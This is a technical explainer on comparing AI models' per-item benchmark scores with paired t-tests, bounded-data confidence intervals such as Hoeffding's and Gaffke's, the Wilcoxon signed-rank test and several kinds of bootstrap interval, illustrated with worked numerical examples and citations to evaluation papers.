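# Bootstrap Confidence Intervals and Wilcoxon Signed-Rank Tests for Comparing AI Models on Per-Item Benchmark Scores

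## Scoring two models on the same items

Developers and researchers compare AI models by running them on benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of items (exam questions, coding problems, moral dilemmas) with a rule for scoring each answer. Once two models have answered the same items, the obvious way to compare them is by their average scores. Part of any gap between the averages is luck, because a different set of equally good items would have given a somewhat different gap and might have put the other model ahead.

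Statisticians have several methods for judging how much of the difference between two models' scores could be due to luck. The paired t-test uses the average difference and its spread. The bootstrap recomputes the average difference on thousands of artificial samples, each made by picking observed items at random with replacement. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive ones with those of the negative ones. Analysts are often advised to prefer the bootstrap or the Wilcoxon test, the "non-parametric" methods, when most differences are small and a few are very large. Whether this is good advice depends partly on what the analyst means by a "better" model.

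Many benchmarks score each item 0 or 1. Others give partial credit. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in second-language education, builds each task's score from pass/fail verdicts on separate criteria, applies penalties, and sets negative scores to 0. For two models scored between 0 and 1, the paired difference on an item is model A's score minus model B's, which can lie anywhere from −1 to +1. The mean difference is the average of the paired differences, with every item counting equally, and it always equals the gap between the two models' averages. Take an invented case of five coding problems, where the score is the share of automatic checks that a model's program passes:

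| Problem | Checks | A passes | B passes | A's score | B's score | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 80 | 70 | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| Total or average | 140 | 104 | 98 | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.06 |

B has the higher average, although A did better on four of the five problems.

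### What the items stand for

An average over five problems is a fact about those five, and uncertainty enters when someone uses it to draw conclusions about other problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) assumes that the items are a random sample from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of possible items. The benchmark average then estimates the average over that population, and so the underlying skill. *L2-Bench* adopts this assumption for its 1,000 tasks. Variation between tasks makes up 85–92% of the variance it reports for a model's overall score, so most of the reported uncertainty comes from which tasks happened to be in the set.

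The alternative is to treat the benchmark as the whole population. Ye (2026) explains in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* that a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences in difficulty are not sampling noise. The remaining noise is the randomness in the model's answers, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model always solves the same 50 of 100 problems and never solves the others. Its score is 0.5 on every repetition, with no noise. If the 100 problems are instead treated as a sample from a larger population, the same score has a margin of error of about ±0.10.

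*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) goes further and argues that, without a population of prompts, the gap on exactly these items is a fixed quantity and no test is needed. That is right for one recorded set of answers, but it doesn't follow if a rerun could change them. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) covers a middle case. It treats the benchmark as a finite population and gives each model only some of the questions, so the uncertainty comes from the questions left out.

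Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 coding problems. Their figures imply that, for a typical model, the interval for performance on new problems was about four times as wide as the interval for performance on those 99. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call the first target "generalized accuracy" and the second "benchmark accuracy". Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy, as NIST, the US standards agency, notes in *New Report*, its summary of that work.

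Researchers disagree about which target suits a comparison of two models. Ye lists comparing two models on the same problems among the uses of the fixed-benchmark reading. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, would limit that reading to cases where the particular questions themselves matter, such as a driving test with published questions or an important open problem. Wang's view seems closer to how people use benchmarks, because a claim like "Model A is better at coding" extends to problems nobody has written yet.

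The population is still an idealisation. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent public problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and concede that this is a census of one time window, not a random draw. Items that share a text or topic further strain the assumption of random sampling, because they are not independent draws. Non-parametric methods also depend on random sampling or randomisation, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*.

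### Standard errors, intervals and tests

The standard error of an estimate is the typical amount by which it would vary from one sample of items to the next. For the mean difference it is

SE = s / √n

where n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the n paired differences. Quadrupling the number of items halves it. The paired t statistic and the 95% confidence interval follow directly:

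t = mean difference / SE

interval = mean difference ± c × SE

The multiplier c comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It is 2.78 for 5 items and 1.98 for 100, and it approaches 1.96 as n grows. Evaluation software often uses 1.96 for any number of items, as in the paired analysis that *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes. For the five coding problems, s is 0.36, the standard error is 0.16, and t is about −0.38. The interval runs from −0.50 to +0.38, which includes zero, so we can't tell from these five problems which model has the higher average.

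The "95%" describes the procedure. If evaluators repeatedly drew fresh samples of items and computed an interval from each, 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean difference, provided the assumptions held. Any single published interval either contains the true value or does not, which is why Greenland and colleagues count "a 95% chance of containing the true effect" among the common misreadings. The actual rate at which intervals contain the true value is called their coverage, and it can fall below 95%. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks of 100 right-or-wrong items and found that the usual 95% interval for one model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

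The null hypothesis here is that the true mean difference is zero. The p-value is the probability of getting a t statistic at least as far from zero as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the method were true. For the five problems it is 0.73. By convention, analysts report a difference when p is at most 0.05, which for the t-test amounts to checking whether the 95% interval excludes zero. The p-value is not the probability that the two models are equal, and a large p-value does not show that they are, since it can also result from having too few items to detect a difference.

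The Type I error rate is how often a test reports a difference when the null hypothesis is true. With a cutoff of 0.05, it should be 5%. The chance that a particular significant result is false is a different quantity, because it also depends on how often the compared models really differ.

Power is the probability that a test will detect a true difference of a given size. It depends on how large that difference is relative to the standard error: 80% power requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the cutoff plus 0.84 for the 80%). Turned around, the number of items needed to detect a difference d is

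n = (2.8 × s / d)²

Miller calculates how many items are needed to detect a difference of 0.03 between two models whose scores are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Miller takes the variance of the paired differences to be 1/9 and gets 969 items. The stated inputs give a variance of 1/12, which lowers the number to about 727.

A significant result can come from a benchmark with little power. If the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the test will miss it half the time. Kotawala reports that Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differ by 0.46 percentage points on HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 items. The p-value is 0.049, but detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many items.

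### What pairing buys

An analyst who has only the two averages and their standard errors must treat the models' results as independent. The standard error of the gap is then √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²). With item-level scores the correct formula has one more term:

SE(A − B) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B) )

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores across items. The formula gives exactly the same number as s / √n computed from the paired differences. The correlation is usually positive because models tend to find the same items hard, and subtracting one score from the other cancels that shared difficulty. Wang compares this to exams. If one student scores 50% this year and another scored 60% on last year's paper, last year's paper may have been easier, but that can't explain the gap if both sat the same paper.

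Suppose each model's average has a standard error of 0.03 and the gap between them is 0.05.

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as independent | 0.042 | −0.033 to 0.133 |
| Paired, correlation 0.5 | 0.030 | −0.009 to 0.109 |
| Paired, correlation 0.8 | 0.019 | 0.013 to 0.087 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the 0.05 gap is distinguishable from zero only if the analysis uses the pairing. If the true difference is also 0.05, power is about 75% with the pairing and 22% without it. Separate error bars on a chart would hide the result, because the intervals around the averages of 0.70 and 0.65 would be 0.64–0.76 and 0.59–0.71, which overlap considerably. Greenland and colleagues warn that even independent groups can differ significantly when their intervals overlap, and positive correlation makes the overlap still less informative.

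Pairing reliably helps, but often by less than a correlation of 0.8 would suggest, because 0.8 is on the high side for single answers scored right or wrong. Pairing cuts the number of items needed by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. Across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found a median factor of 2.15 (r ≈ 0.53), with a range from 1.33 (r ≈ 0.25) to 5.39 (r ≈ 0.81). Wang's rule of thumb, based on more than a hundred thousand model pairs, is that the standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. In the example above, the correlation would have to reach about 0.64 before a gap of 0.05 became significant.

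Averaging several answers per item can raise the correlation between the two models' scores, because it reduces the random variation that weakens the correlation. For HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang puts the standard error of a typical difference between two models at 6 percentage points unpaired, 4 paired, and 1 to 2 when paired and averaged over repeated answers. Wang's data are all right-or-wrong scores, so the rule of thumb remains untested on graded scores.

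Pairing can also widen an interval. In the five coding problems, the two models' scores are negatively correlated because A does very badly on the problem where B does best. The paired standard error is therefore larger, at 0.16 compared with 0.14 from the independent formula, but it is still the one to use.

### Average, typical item and total

The same five problems support two opposite verdicts, depending on what "better" means.

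B's average is higher by 0.06. The paired t-test and a bootstrap of the mean difference can both be used to compare the models' averages. The mean difference gives every problem equal weight and counts each difference in proportion to its size, so a difference of 0.7 on one problem outweighs differences of 0.1 on four others. It is the natural measure when the score itself matters and a loss of 0.7 is seven times as bad as a loss of 0.1.

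Model A does better on a typical item. It scores higher on four problems out of five, and the median difference is +0.1. The signed-rank test is closer to comparing the models on a typical item than to comparing their averages, though it doesn't quite measure the median either. The typical-item comparison is useful to someone who will give a model a single task and wants the better chance of a slightly better answer.

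A also scores more in total, with 104 of 140 checks passed against B's 98, but for a different reason. Problem 5 contains 100 of the checks, and A's ten-check lead there more than makes up for passing seven fewer than B on problem 4. If B had passed 80 checks on problem 5 and A 70, B would have led the total by 14 checks, although A would still have won three of the five problems.

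## What bounded, skewed and heavy-tailed scores do to a t-test

An analyst comparing averages can use the paired t-test, but textbooks derive it for normally distributed data, and benchmark scores are not normally distributed. They have fixed limits and often pile up at 0 and 1, and two good models tie on many items. Boundedness, skew and heavy tails each affect the t-test differently, though papers describing such scores sometimes use the terms interchangeably.

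### Three properties that are easy to confuse

A score is bounded if it can't go beyond limits known in advance. For scores between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the paired differences can't exceed 1.

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is:

skewness = average of (d − μ)³ / σ³

Here d is a paired difference, and μ and σ are the population mean and standard deviation of d. Any symmetric distribution has a skewness of 0. The exponential distribution, which has a long right tail, has a skewness of 2. The differences on the five coding problems have a skewness of −1.5, because the one large difference favours B.

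A paired test analyzes the differences between scores, and their skewness can be small even when the scores themselves are very skewed. Two strong models may both score near 1 on most items and occasionally fail badly. If their failures are equally common and equally bad, the differences are roughly symmetric.

In the strict sense, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls only slowly as they get larger. In severe cases the variance is infinite and the usual large-sample theory fails. Bounded scores can't be heavy-tailed in this sense, and their variance is always finite. Benchmark papers usually use the term to mean that most differences are near zero and a few are near the bounds.

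That looser meaning covers cases in which a t-test behaves very differently. Suppose models A and B tie on 98% of items and each wins by a full point on 1%. The skewness of the differences is 0. If A instead wins by a full point on all of the remaining 2%, the skewness is 6.9. Large differences are equally common in both cases, but only the second skews the t-test's errors toward one side.

### Does the t-test need normal scores?

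People often argue that analysts need a non-parametric test because the t-test requires normal scores and their scores are not normal. In *Spark-LLM-Eval*, which describes software for large evaluations, Mitra (2026) similarly recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for non-normal continuous scores at any sample size.

It is true that the scores are not normal. No bounded score can be exactly normal, since a normal distribution has no limits.

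The t-test does not need normal scores on benchmarks of reasonable size. The t statistic follows Student's t distribution exactly when the differences are normal, but the test still works approximately as long as the mean difference would be close to normal over repeated samples of items and s is a good estimate of σ. By the central limit theorem, the average of independent values with finite variance approaches a normal distribution as the number of values grows, whatever the shape of the individual values' distribution. The estimate s also approaches σ as the number of items grows.

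The central limit theorem doesn't specify how many items are enough, and skewed differences can require a lot of them. Hesterberg (2014) explains why in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*. When the differences have a long right tail, a sample that happens to miss the large positive ones has a low mean and a small standard deviation s, so t is strongly negative. A sample with more than its share of large differences has a high mean but also a large s, which limits how large t gets. The t statistic ends up skewed in the opposite direction to the data, and twice as skewed as the mean.

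For a 95% interval or a two-sided test at 0.05, each tail should have an error rate of 2.5%. Hesterberg's approximation for the departure from that rate is

error in each tail ≈ (skewness / (6√n)) × (2z² + 1) × φ(z) ≈ 0.085 × skewness / √n

where z is 1.96 and φ is the normal density. With a skewness of 2 and 100 items, the error is 1.7 percentage points. So if A has a few large wins and the true averages are equal, the test will wrongly favour B about 4.2% of the time and A about 0.8% of the time. If σ were known, the error at the same cutoffs would be about a third as large, so most of the trouble comes from estimating the spread.

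The required number of items grows with the square of the skewness:

| Skewness of the differences | Items for 2.25–2.75% in each tail | Items for 1.5–3.5% in each tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,145 | 72 |
| 2 | 4,578 | 286 |
| 5 | about 28,600 | about 1,790 |

In Hesterberg's simulations with exponential data, which have a skewness of 2, meeting the strict tolerance took closer to 5,000 observations. The usual recommendation of at least 30, cited in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (Learned-Miller and Thomas, 2019), is far too few by this standard. The error also shrinks slowly as items are added. In an example from *The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem* (2021) with a skewness of 5.07, the largest error of the normal approximation is almost 0.05 for 50 observations and still above 0.03 for 100.

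The two-sided error rate can stay near 5% despite all of this, because one tail gains roughly what the other loses. *Explicit non-asymptotic bounds for the distance to the first-order Edgeworth expansion* (2021) concludes from this cancellation that the distortion is specific to one-sided tests. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Normality*, object that people act on the direction of a result. They repeatedly drew groups of 100 and 1,000 users from the same data on videos published on an online platform, so any difference was due to chance. False positives in favour of the larger group were too common and those against it too rare. Their groups were independent and unequal in size, which adds skewness that a paired comparison avoids, but direction also matters for benchmarks because leaderboard readers want to know which model is better. A two-sided error rate of 5% doesn't guarantee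 that false positives favour each model equally often.

Even where the error is too large, it doesn't follow that a non-parametric test is the remedy. The signed-rank test responds to a different centre of the differences, so switching to it changes the question. An analyst who wants the average can correct the t interval instead. Hesterberg's version is

interval = mean difference + SE × (k(1 + 2c²) ± c), with k = skewness / (6√n)

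where c is the usual t multiplier. For 200 items and a skewness of 2, the interval runs from 1.77 standard errors below the mean to 2.18 above it, where the ordinary interval has 1.97 on each side. In the exponential simulations this correction reached the strict tolerance with about 220 observations.

### Miller's position and the reply

Miller argues that the central limit theorem applies to any evaluation with many questions and finite-variance scores, so bootstrapping is unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. This is hard to dispute for a plain average of independent items, because the bootstrap's standard error is almost exactly s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the item scores, and the formula gives this without resampling. The same formula works for graded scores, provided s is calculated from those scores. Miller points out that Meta's Llama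 3 report applied the formula for right-or-wrong scores, √(p(1 − p)/n), to fractional scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

Bowyer and colleagues reply that many benchmarks are not large. FrontierMath has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems, and LiveBench averaged 55 examples per task when they wrote. Splitting a large benchmark into subtasks can also leave few items in each. But the bootstrap also gave intervals that were too narrow in their small-sample simulations, so their reply doesn't support using it. They recommend intervals designed for right-or-wrong scores, along with Bayesian ones. Their simulations cover only right-or-wrong scores and the F1 score, a summary of classification errors, so they don't show how many items graded scores need.

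Miller doesn't say how many questions count as large. Bowyer and colleagues, whose title warns against using the theorem with fewer than "a few hundred" data points, reject any fixed cutoff because the answer is "extremely context-dependent". Much depends on skewness. By the looser standard in the table above, a few hundred items are enough when the skewness of the differences is 2 or less, but far too few when it is 5. Miller's advice therefore seems right for benchmarks with many hundreds of items and fairly balanced differences, while the warning is right for small benchmarks and for some large ones where a few big differences all favour the same model.

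### A difference that the sample misses

The skewness formula becomes inaccurate when large differences are so rare that most samples contain none. Suppose A scores 1 and B scores 0 on one item in 500, and they tie on all the others. The true mean difference is 0.002. The probability that a random sample of 100 items contains none of the items where they differ is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%.

In those 82% of benchmarks, every paired difference is 0, so the standard deviation is 0 and the 95% t interval runs from 0 to 0. This suggests perfect precision, but the interval misses the true value. Over repeated samples, the t interval contains the true value only 18% of the time. Other methods that rely only on the observed spread do no better, because every bootstrap resample of 100 zeros is another 100 zeros, and ranking the differences or flipping their signs produces no variation either.

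A mean difference of 0.002 hardly matters in practice, but 100 ties can't show that the difference is that small. If A won outright on 3% of all items, a sample of 100 would still contain none of those items 4.8% of the time, so the true mean difference could plausibly be as large as 0.03 in either direction. An analyst would need about 1,500 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one item of a type that occurs once in 500.

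In *Exact, narrow and fast*, Abraham (2026) searched for such failures by calculating the coverage of the 95% t interval for a grid of 3,321 distributions of scores of 0, ½ or 1. The worst coverage was 6% with 5 observations, 12% with 10 and 31% with 30. These figures equal the chances that an outcome with a probability of 1 in 80, the smallest nonzero probability in the grid, appears in the sample at least once. Rarer outcomes would lower the coverage further, so no number of items makes the t interval reliable for every distribution of bounded scores. However, the interval also misses by less as the outcomes get rarer.

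### What known limits buy

Because a bounded score limits how much an unseen item can affect the mean, statisticians can construct confidence intervals for the mean with at least 95% coverage at every sample size. The items must be independent and the score limits must be fixed in advance rather than taken from the data, but the distribution can have any shape within those limits.

The simplest comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For differences between −1 and +1, the average of exp(λ(d − μ)) is at most exp(λ²/2), whatever the distribution and whatever the number λ. With n independent items, these bounds multiply. Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with average M reaches a value v with probability at most M/v, then gives

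P(mean difference − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(nλ²/2 − nλε)

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = ε, where it equals exp(−nε²/2). The same bound holds in the other direction. Setting the sum of the two to 0.05 gives

ε = √(2 ln 40 / n)

which is 0.27 for 100 items. For the five coding problems it is 1.21, so the interval covers every possible value and rules out nothing. Hoeffding's interval is wide because it ignores the observed spread and allows for the worst case.

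Empirical Bernstein intervals use the spread but add a safety margin. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound for scores between 0 and 1. Rescaled to differences between −1 and +1, it gives an interval that extends on each side of the mean difference by

√(2s² ln 80 / n) + 14 ln 80 / (3(n − 1))

The second term doesn't depend on s, so it stays positive even when all the observed differences are identical. For 100 ties, it gives ±0.21. It shrinks faster than the first term as the number of items grows, so the width of the interval then depends mainly on the spread of the differences.

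*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) obtains narrower intervals from a gambling argument. To test whether the true mean difference is m, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on the items one by one. Each item multiplies the money by 1 + λ(d − m), where d is the score difference on that item and the gambler chooses λ before seeing it. Because the scores are bounded, the gambler can choose λ so that the money never falls below zero. If m is the true mean, the bets are fair and no strategy can raise the expected amount above 1, so the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The 95% interval contains every m for which the money has not reached 20.

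For a two-sided interval, the gambler can split the money between betting that the mean is above m and betting that it is below. With the 100 ties and m = 0.08, the half-unit bet on "below", with λ = −0.5, grows by 4% per item and ends at 0.5 × 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 25 units, so the interval excludes 0.08. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas set the bets from the mean and spread of the earlier items, so they can bet more when the scores vary little.

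Since 2026, Gaffke's confidence interval has been a better option for most benchmark comparisons. Norbert Gaffke proposed the corresponding test in 2005 without proving that it was valid, and Learned-Miller and Thomas studied the interval as a conjecture. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*, report that Vlassis and Thomas have proved the interval valid. To find the lower limit, the analyst adds one imaginary item with the worst possible difference, −1, and averages all n + 1 differences with random weights, made by drawing exponential random numbers and dividing them by their sum. The lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of this average over repeated draws of the weights. For the upper limit, the imaginary item is +1 and the percentile is the 97.5th.

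For 100 ties, Gaffke's interval is ±0.036. The following table compares the methods when half the items have a difference of +0.2 and half have −0.2:

| Items | t interval | Gaffke | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.040 | ±0.054 | ±0.266 | ±0.272 |
| 1,000 | ±0.012 | ±0.014 | ±0.039 | ±0.086 |
| 10,000 | ±0.0039 | ±0.0040 | ±0.0080 | ±0.027 |

Ming and colleagues prove that Gaffke's interval becomes as narrow as the normal one as n grows. They call it "inadmissible" in their title because some valid method is never wider and is sometimes narrower, but they don't have a generally useful replacement. In Abraham's comparisons with up to 30 observations, Gaffke's interval was 17–20% narrower than the betting interval. Abraham has also released Python and R packages that compute it in under a millisecond, so calculation is no longer a reason to avoid it.

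Scores without limits, such as running time or cost, allow no such guarantee. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that a method which is valid for every distribution with a finite mean can't give a useful interval for that mean. Jain, Hickernell and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo*, state that this result applies when the permitted distributions include every possible mean and any mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted. A 95% confidence set must then contain any given wrong value at least 95% of the time. As in the one-in-500 problem, a value can be too rare to appear in the sample, but without a cap it can also be large enough to move the mean anywhere. When scores are bounded, a rare item can move the mean only in proportion to its frequency.

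*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) concludes that distribution-free intervals for a mean require bounded data. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) describes other finite-sample methods that replace bounded data with assumptions about the variance or the tails. A non-parametric method still needs one of these assumptions when the target is a mean.

### Choosing the test by checking for normality

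Mitra's software uses a Shapiro–Wilk test to help users choose between the t-test and the signed-rank test. The Shapiro–Wilk test measures how closely the sorted data match values expected from a normal sample. Mitra's guidelines recommend the t-test for normal data with more than 30 items and the signed-rank test for non-normal data of any size.

This checks whether the individual differences are normal, but the t-test depends on the distribution of their average. Mitra writes that the central limit theorem makes the differences approximately normal in large samples, but the theorem applies to the average. Adding more items doesn't make the differences themselves more normal, and it makes a normality test more likely to detect the departure. On a large benchmark, the check will therefore reject normality almost every time, just when the t-test is most accurate. On a small benchmark, it has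 little power and may pass data for which the t-test is unreliable. For the 100 ties, the check's statistic is undefined because it divides by the spread of the differences, which is zero.

The check also makes the meaning of "better" depend on the shape of the data. For the five coding problems, the Shapiro–Wilk test rejects normality with p below 0.01, so the analyst would use the signed-rank test. On a larger benchmark with the same pattern, that choice could reverse the verdict from B to A. The reported p-value is also calculated as if the test had been fixed in advance, so it doesn't account for the selection step.

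A better approach is to choose the target first, then estimate the skewness of the differences and compare it with √n. This check can still miss severe skewness, because the skewness of n observed values can't exceed (n − 2)/√(n − 1). That limit is 9.8 for 100 items, while the population in the one-in-500 example has a skewness of 22. A low estimate on a small benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the t-test is reliable, and Gaffke's interval is the safer choice for comparing averages.

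## Bootstrap confidence intervals

Analysts often choose the bootstrap because the per-item score differences are skewed or the benchmark is small. The most common version corrects for only about a third of the skewness, and on small benchmarks it tends to be less accurate than the t interval. Better versions exist, but few evaluation papers use them.

### Resampling the items

For a benchmark of n items that both models have answered, the procedure is:

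1. Draw n items at random with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Average each model's scores on the drawn items, and subtract B's average from A's.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times, say 10,000.
4. Sort the resulting mean differences. Their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the limits of a 95% interval.

Each set of drawn items is called a resample. For the five coding problems, one resample might contain problems 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5. A averages 0.56 on it and B averages 0.78, so the mean difference is −0.22, compared with −0.06 on the original five.

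Each bootstrap resample must use the same items for both models. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025), which compares ways of training small language models, draws one list of item numbers per resample and applies it to every method. This is equivalent to resampling the paired differences. If an analyst drew items separately for A and B, the effects of item difficulty that the models share would no longer cancel in the score difference, and the interval would usually be too wide.

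Ideally, evaluators would draw many new benchmarks from the population of items and record how far each average fell from the true mean. Because they have only one benchmark, *Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979) proposed treating its n items as the population, each with probability 1/n, and drawing resamples from that. The distances between the resample means and the observed mean are then used to estimate how far the observed mean might be from the true one. This estimate would be exact if the population had the same distribution as the sample, and it should be nearly right for a large random sample because the two distributions are close.

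The method therefore assumes that the items are independent random draws and that there are enough of them to show the shape of the population. It can't reproduce a kind of item that the sample missed, as in the one-in-500 example. It also can't improve the estimate itself, however many resamples the analyst draws, because the resampled means centre on the observed difference rather than the true one.

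### Five differences by hand

Suppose the paired differences on five items are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.2. Each draw has a one-in-five chance of picking the 1, so the binomial distribution gives the exact probability of every possible resampled mean:

| Number of 1s drawn | Mean difference | Probability | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 41.0% | 73.7% |
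| 2 | 0.4 | 20.5% | 94.2% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 5.1% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6% | 99.97% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.03% | 100% |

The cumulative probability passes 2.5% at a mean of 0 and 97.5% at a mean of 0.6, so the 95% percentile interval is 0 to 0.6. The t interval, with a standard error of 0.2 and a multiplier of 2.78, is −0.36 to 0.76.

The percentile interval extends 0.2 below the mean and 0.4 above it. It is right for the upper side to be longer, because a sample this small could easily contain too few of A's rare wins. But the interval can't go below zero, since no average of these five values is negative, and that limit would be reasonable only if B could never beat A. The t interval allows for unseen items that B wins, and its multiplier allows for having estimated the spread from five values. However, it extends equally far in both directions and can extend beyond the range of possible differences.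 For the differences 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, it is −0.28 to 1.08.

Gaffke's interval has guaranteed coverage. For the original five differences it is −0.45 to 0.72, which is much closer to the t interval than to the bootstrap interval. The coding problems have the same pattern, with four equal differences and one far from them. Their percentile interval is −0.38 to 0.10, and its upper limit is the largest difference in the data.

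### Four kinds of bootstrap interval

Analysts can compute an interval from the same resamples in several ways. Let m be the observed mean difference, SE its standard error, and q(2.5) and q(97.5) the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled means.

The **percentile interval** is the one from step 4:

q(2.5) to q(97.5)

The **basic interval**, also called the reverse percentile interval, treats the resampled means as a record of estimation errors. If resampled means often exceed m by 0.4, then m may exceed the true mean by 0.4, so the lower limit should be 0.4 below m:

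2m − q(97.5) to 2m − q(2.5)

For the five differences this gives −0.2 to 0.4. The interval extends further on the side away from the long tail, which is the wrong direction, even though its logic looks sounder than that of the percentile interval. A sample with few of the large wins also has a small spread, so its resamples understate how far the true mean could lie above the sample mean.

The **studentized interval**, or bootstrap t, deals with this by measuring each error in standard errors. For every resample the analyst computes

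t\* = (resampled mean − m) / SE\*

where SE\* is the standard error calculated from that resample. The interval is

m − SE × t\*(97.5) to m − SE × t\*(2.5)

This is a t interval whose multipliers come from the data instead of Student's table. Efron expected in 1979 that a standardised quantity would bootstrap better than a raw one. For a mean, SE\* is the resample's standard deviation divided by √n, so it takes little extra computing. The method needs some variation in each resample. In the five-difference example, a third of the resamples contain only zeros, so their SE\* is 0 and the interval has no usable upper limit.

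The **BCa interval** (bias-corrected and accelerated) returns to the resampled means but reads off different percentiles. Efron and Narasimhan (2021), in *Easy-to-Use Programs for Bootstrap CIs*, list three corrections to the standard interval. BCa uses the actual shape of the bootstrap distribution, corrects for bias, and allows the standard error to change with the true value, which is the "acceleration". The cumulative probabilities at which to read the limits are

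Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) ), with z = −1.96 and z = +1.96

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bias term z₀ is the normal quantile of the share of resampled means below m, so it is zero when half of them are below m. To find the acceleration a, the analyst recomputes the statistic with each item left out in turn. For a mean, a equals skewness/(6√n). If both terms are zero, the formula gives the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

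For the five differences, a is 0.11 and z₀ is 0.08, so BCa uses the 7.1st and 99.7th percentiles and gives an interval from 0 to 0.8. This interval depends on how ties with m are counted, which few users would check. The resampled mean equals m exactly in 41% of resamples, and this calculation counts half of those ties as below m, as the statistics package MedCalc does. Counting none of them as below m would give an upper limit of 0.4, and counting all of them would give 1.0. The choice matters less with more items, because exact ties between averages become rarer.

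### How much of the skewness each one corrects

In large samples, these intervals all have the form

m + SE × (shift ± 1.96)

and differ mainly in the shift. With k = skewness/(6√n), the ordinary t interval has no shift. The percentile interval has a shift of 2.84k, the basic interval −2.84k, and the studentized and BCa intervals 8.68k, which is the full correction. The percentile interval therefore makes about a third of the correction it should, and the basic interval makes the same adjustment in the wrong direction.

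The table shows the limits for 100 items with a skewness of 2. The last column gives the number of items needed to meet the strict tolerance of 2.25–2.75% in each tail. These item counts come from the simulations with exponential data in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*.

| Interval | Standard errors below the mean | Standard errors above the mean | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
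| t | 1.96 | 1.96 | 4,815 |
| Percentile | 1.87 | 2.05 | 2,383 |
| Basic | 2.05 | 1.87 | over 8,000 |
| Studentized | 1.67 | 2.25 | 101 |
| BCa | 1.67 | 2.25 | not simulated |

The gap between 101 and 2,383 items is large because the errors shrink at different rates. Quadrupling the number of items halves the error of the t, percentile and basic intervals, but cuts the error of the studentized and BCa intervals to about a quarter. *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (DiCiccio and Efron, 1996) describes the goal of such methods as improving on the standard interval's accuracy "by an order of magnitude".

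Hesterberg found the same pattern in real data, 1,664 repair times from the telephone company Verizon. The t interval for their mean would fall entirely below the true value about 3.5% of the time instead of 2.5%, and the percentile interval about 3.2% of the time. The studentized interval was more than three times as lopsided as the percentile interval and nearly matched the skewness-corrected t formula from the previous section. For a plain mean difference, that formula gives most of the benefit without resampling.

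These comparisons leave out a problem that affects small benchmarks even when the differences are perfectly symmetric. The bootstrap treats the sample as the population, so it divides by n where the usual standard deviation divides by n − 1. The percentile interval also has no equivalent of the larger t multiplier for small samples. For normal data, Hesterberg's figures imply the following:

| Items | Width of the percentile interval relative to t | Misses on each side (target 2.5%) |
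|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 82% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 91% | 3.6% |
| 40 | 96% | 3.0% |
| 80 | 98% | 2.8% |

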